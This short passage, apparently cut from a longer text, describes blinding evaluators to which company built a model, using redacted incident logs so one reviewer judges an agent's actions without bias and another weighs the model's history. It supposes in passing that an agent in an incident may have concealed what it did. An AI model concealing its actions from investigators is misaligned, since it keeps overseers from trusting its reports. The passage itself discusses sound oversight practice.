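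The developer can often hide only part of the source. It could tell graders that a reply came from a supplement seller's chatbot, and what instructions the seller gave it, but not which company built the underlying model. In an incident investigation, one person could remove the company's name from the logs so that a second person can assess what the agent did, and how strongly the details suggest concealment, without being influenced by the model's reputation. A third person, who knows the model's history, could then consider that assessment together with the earlier incidents.
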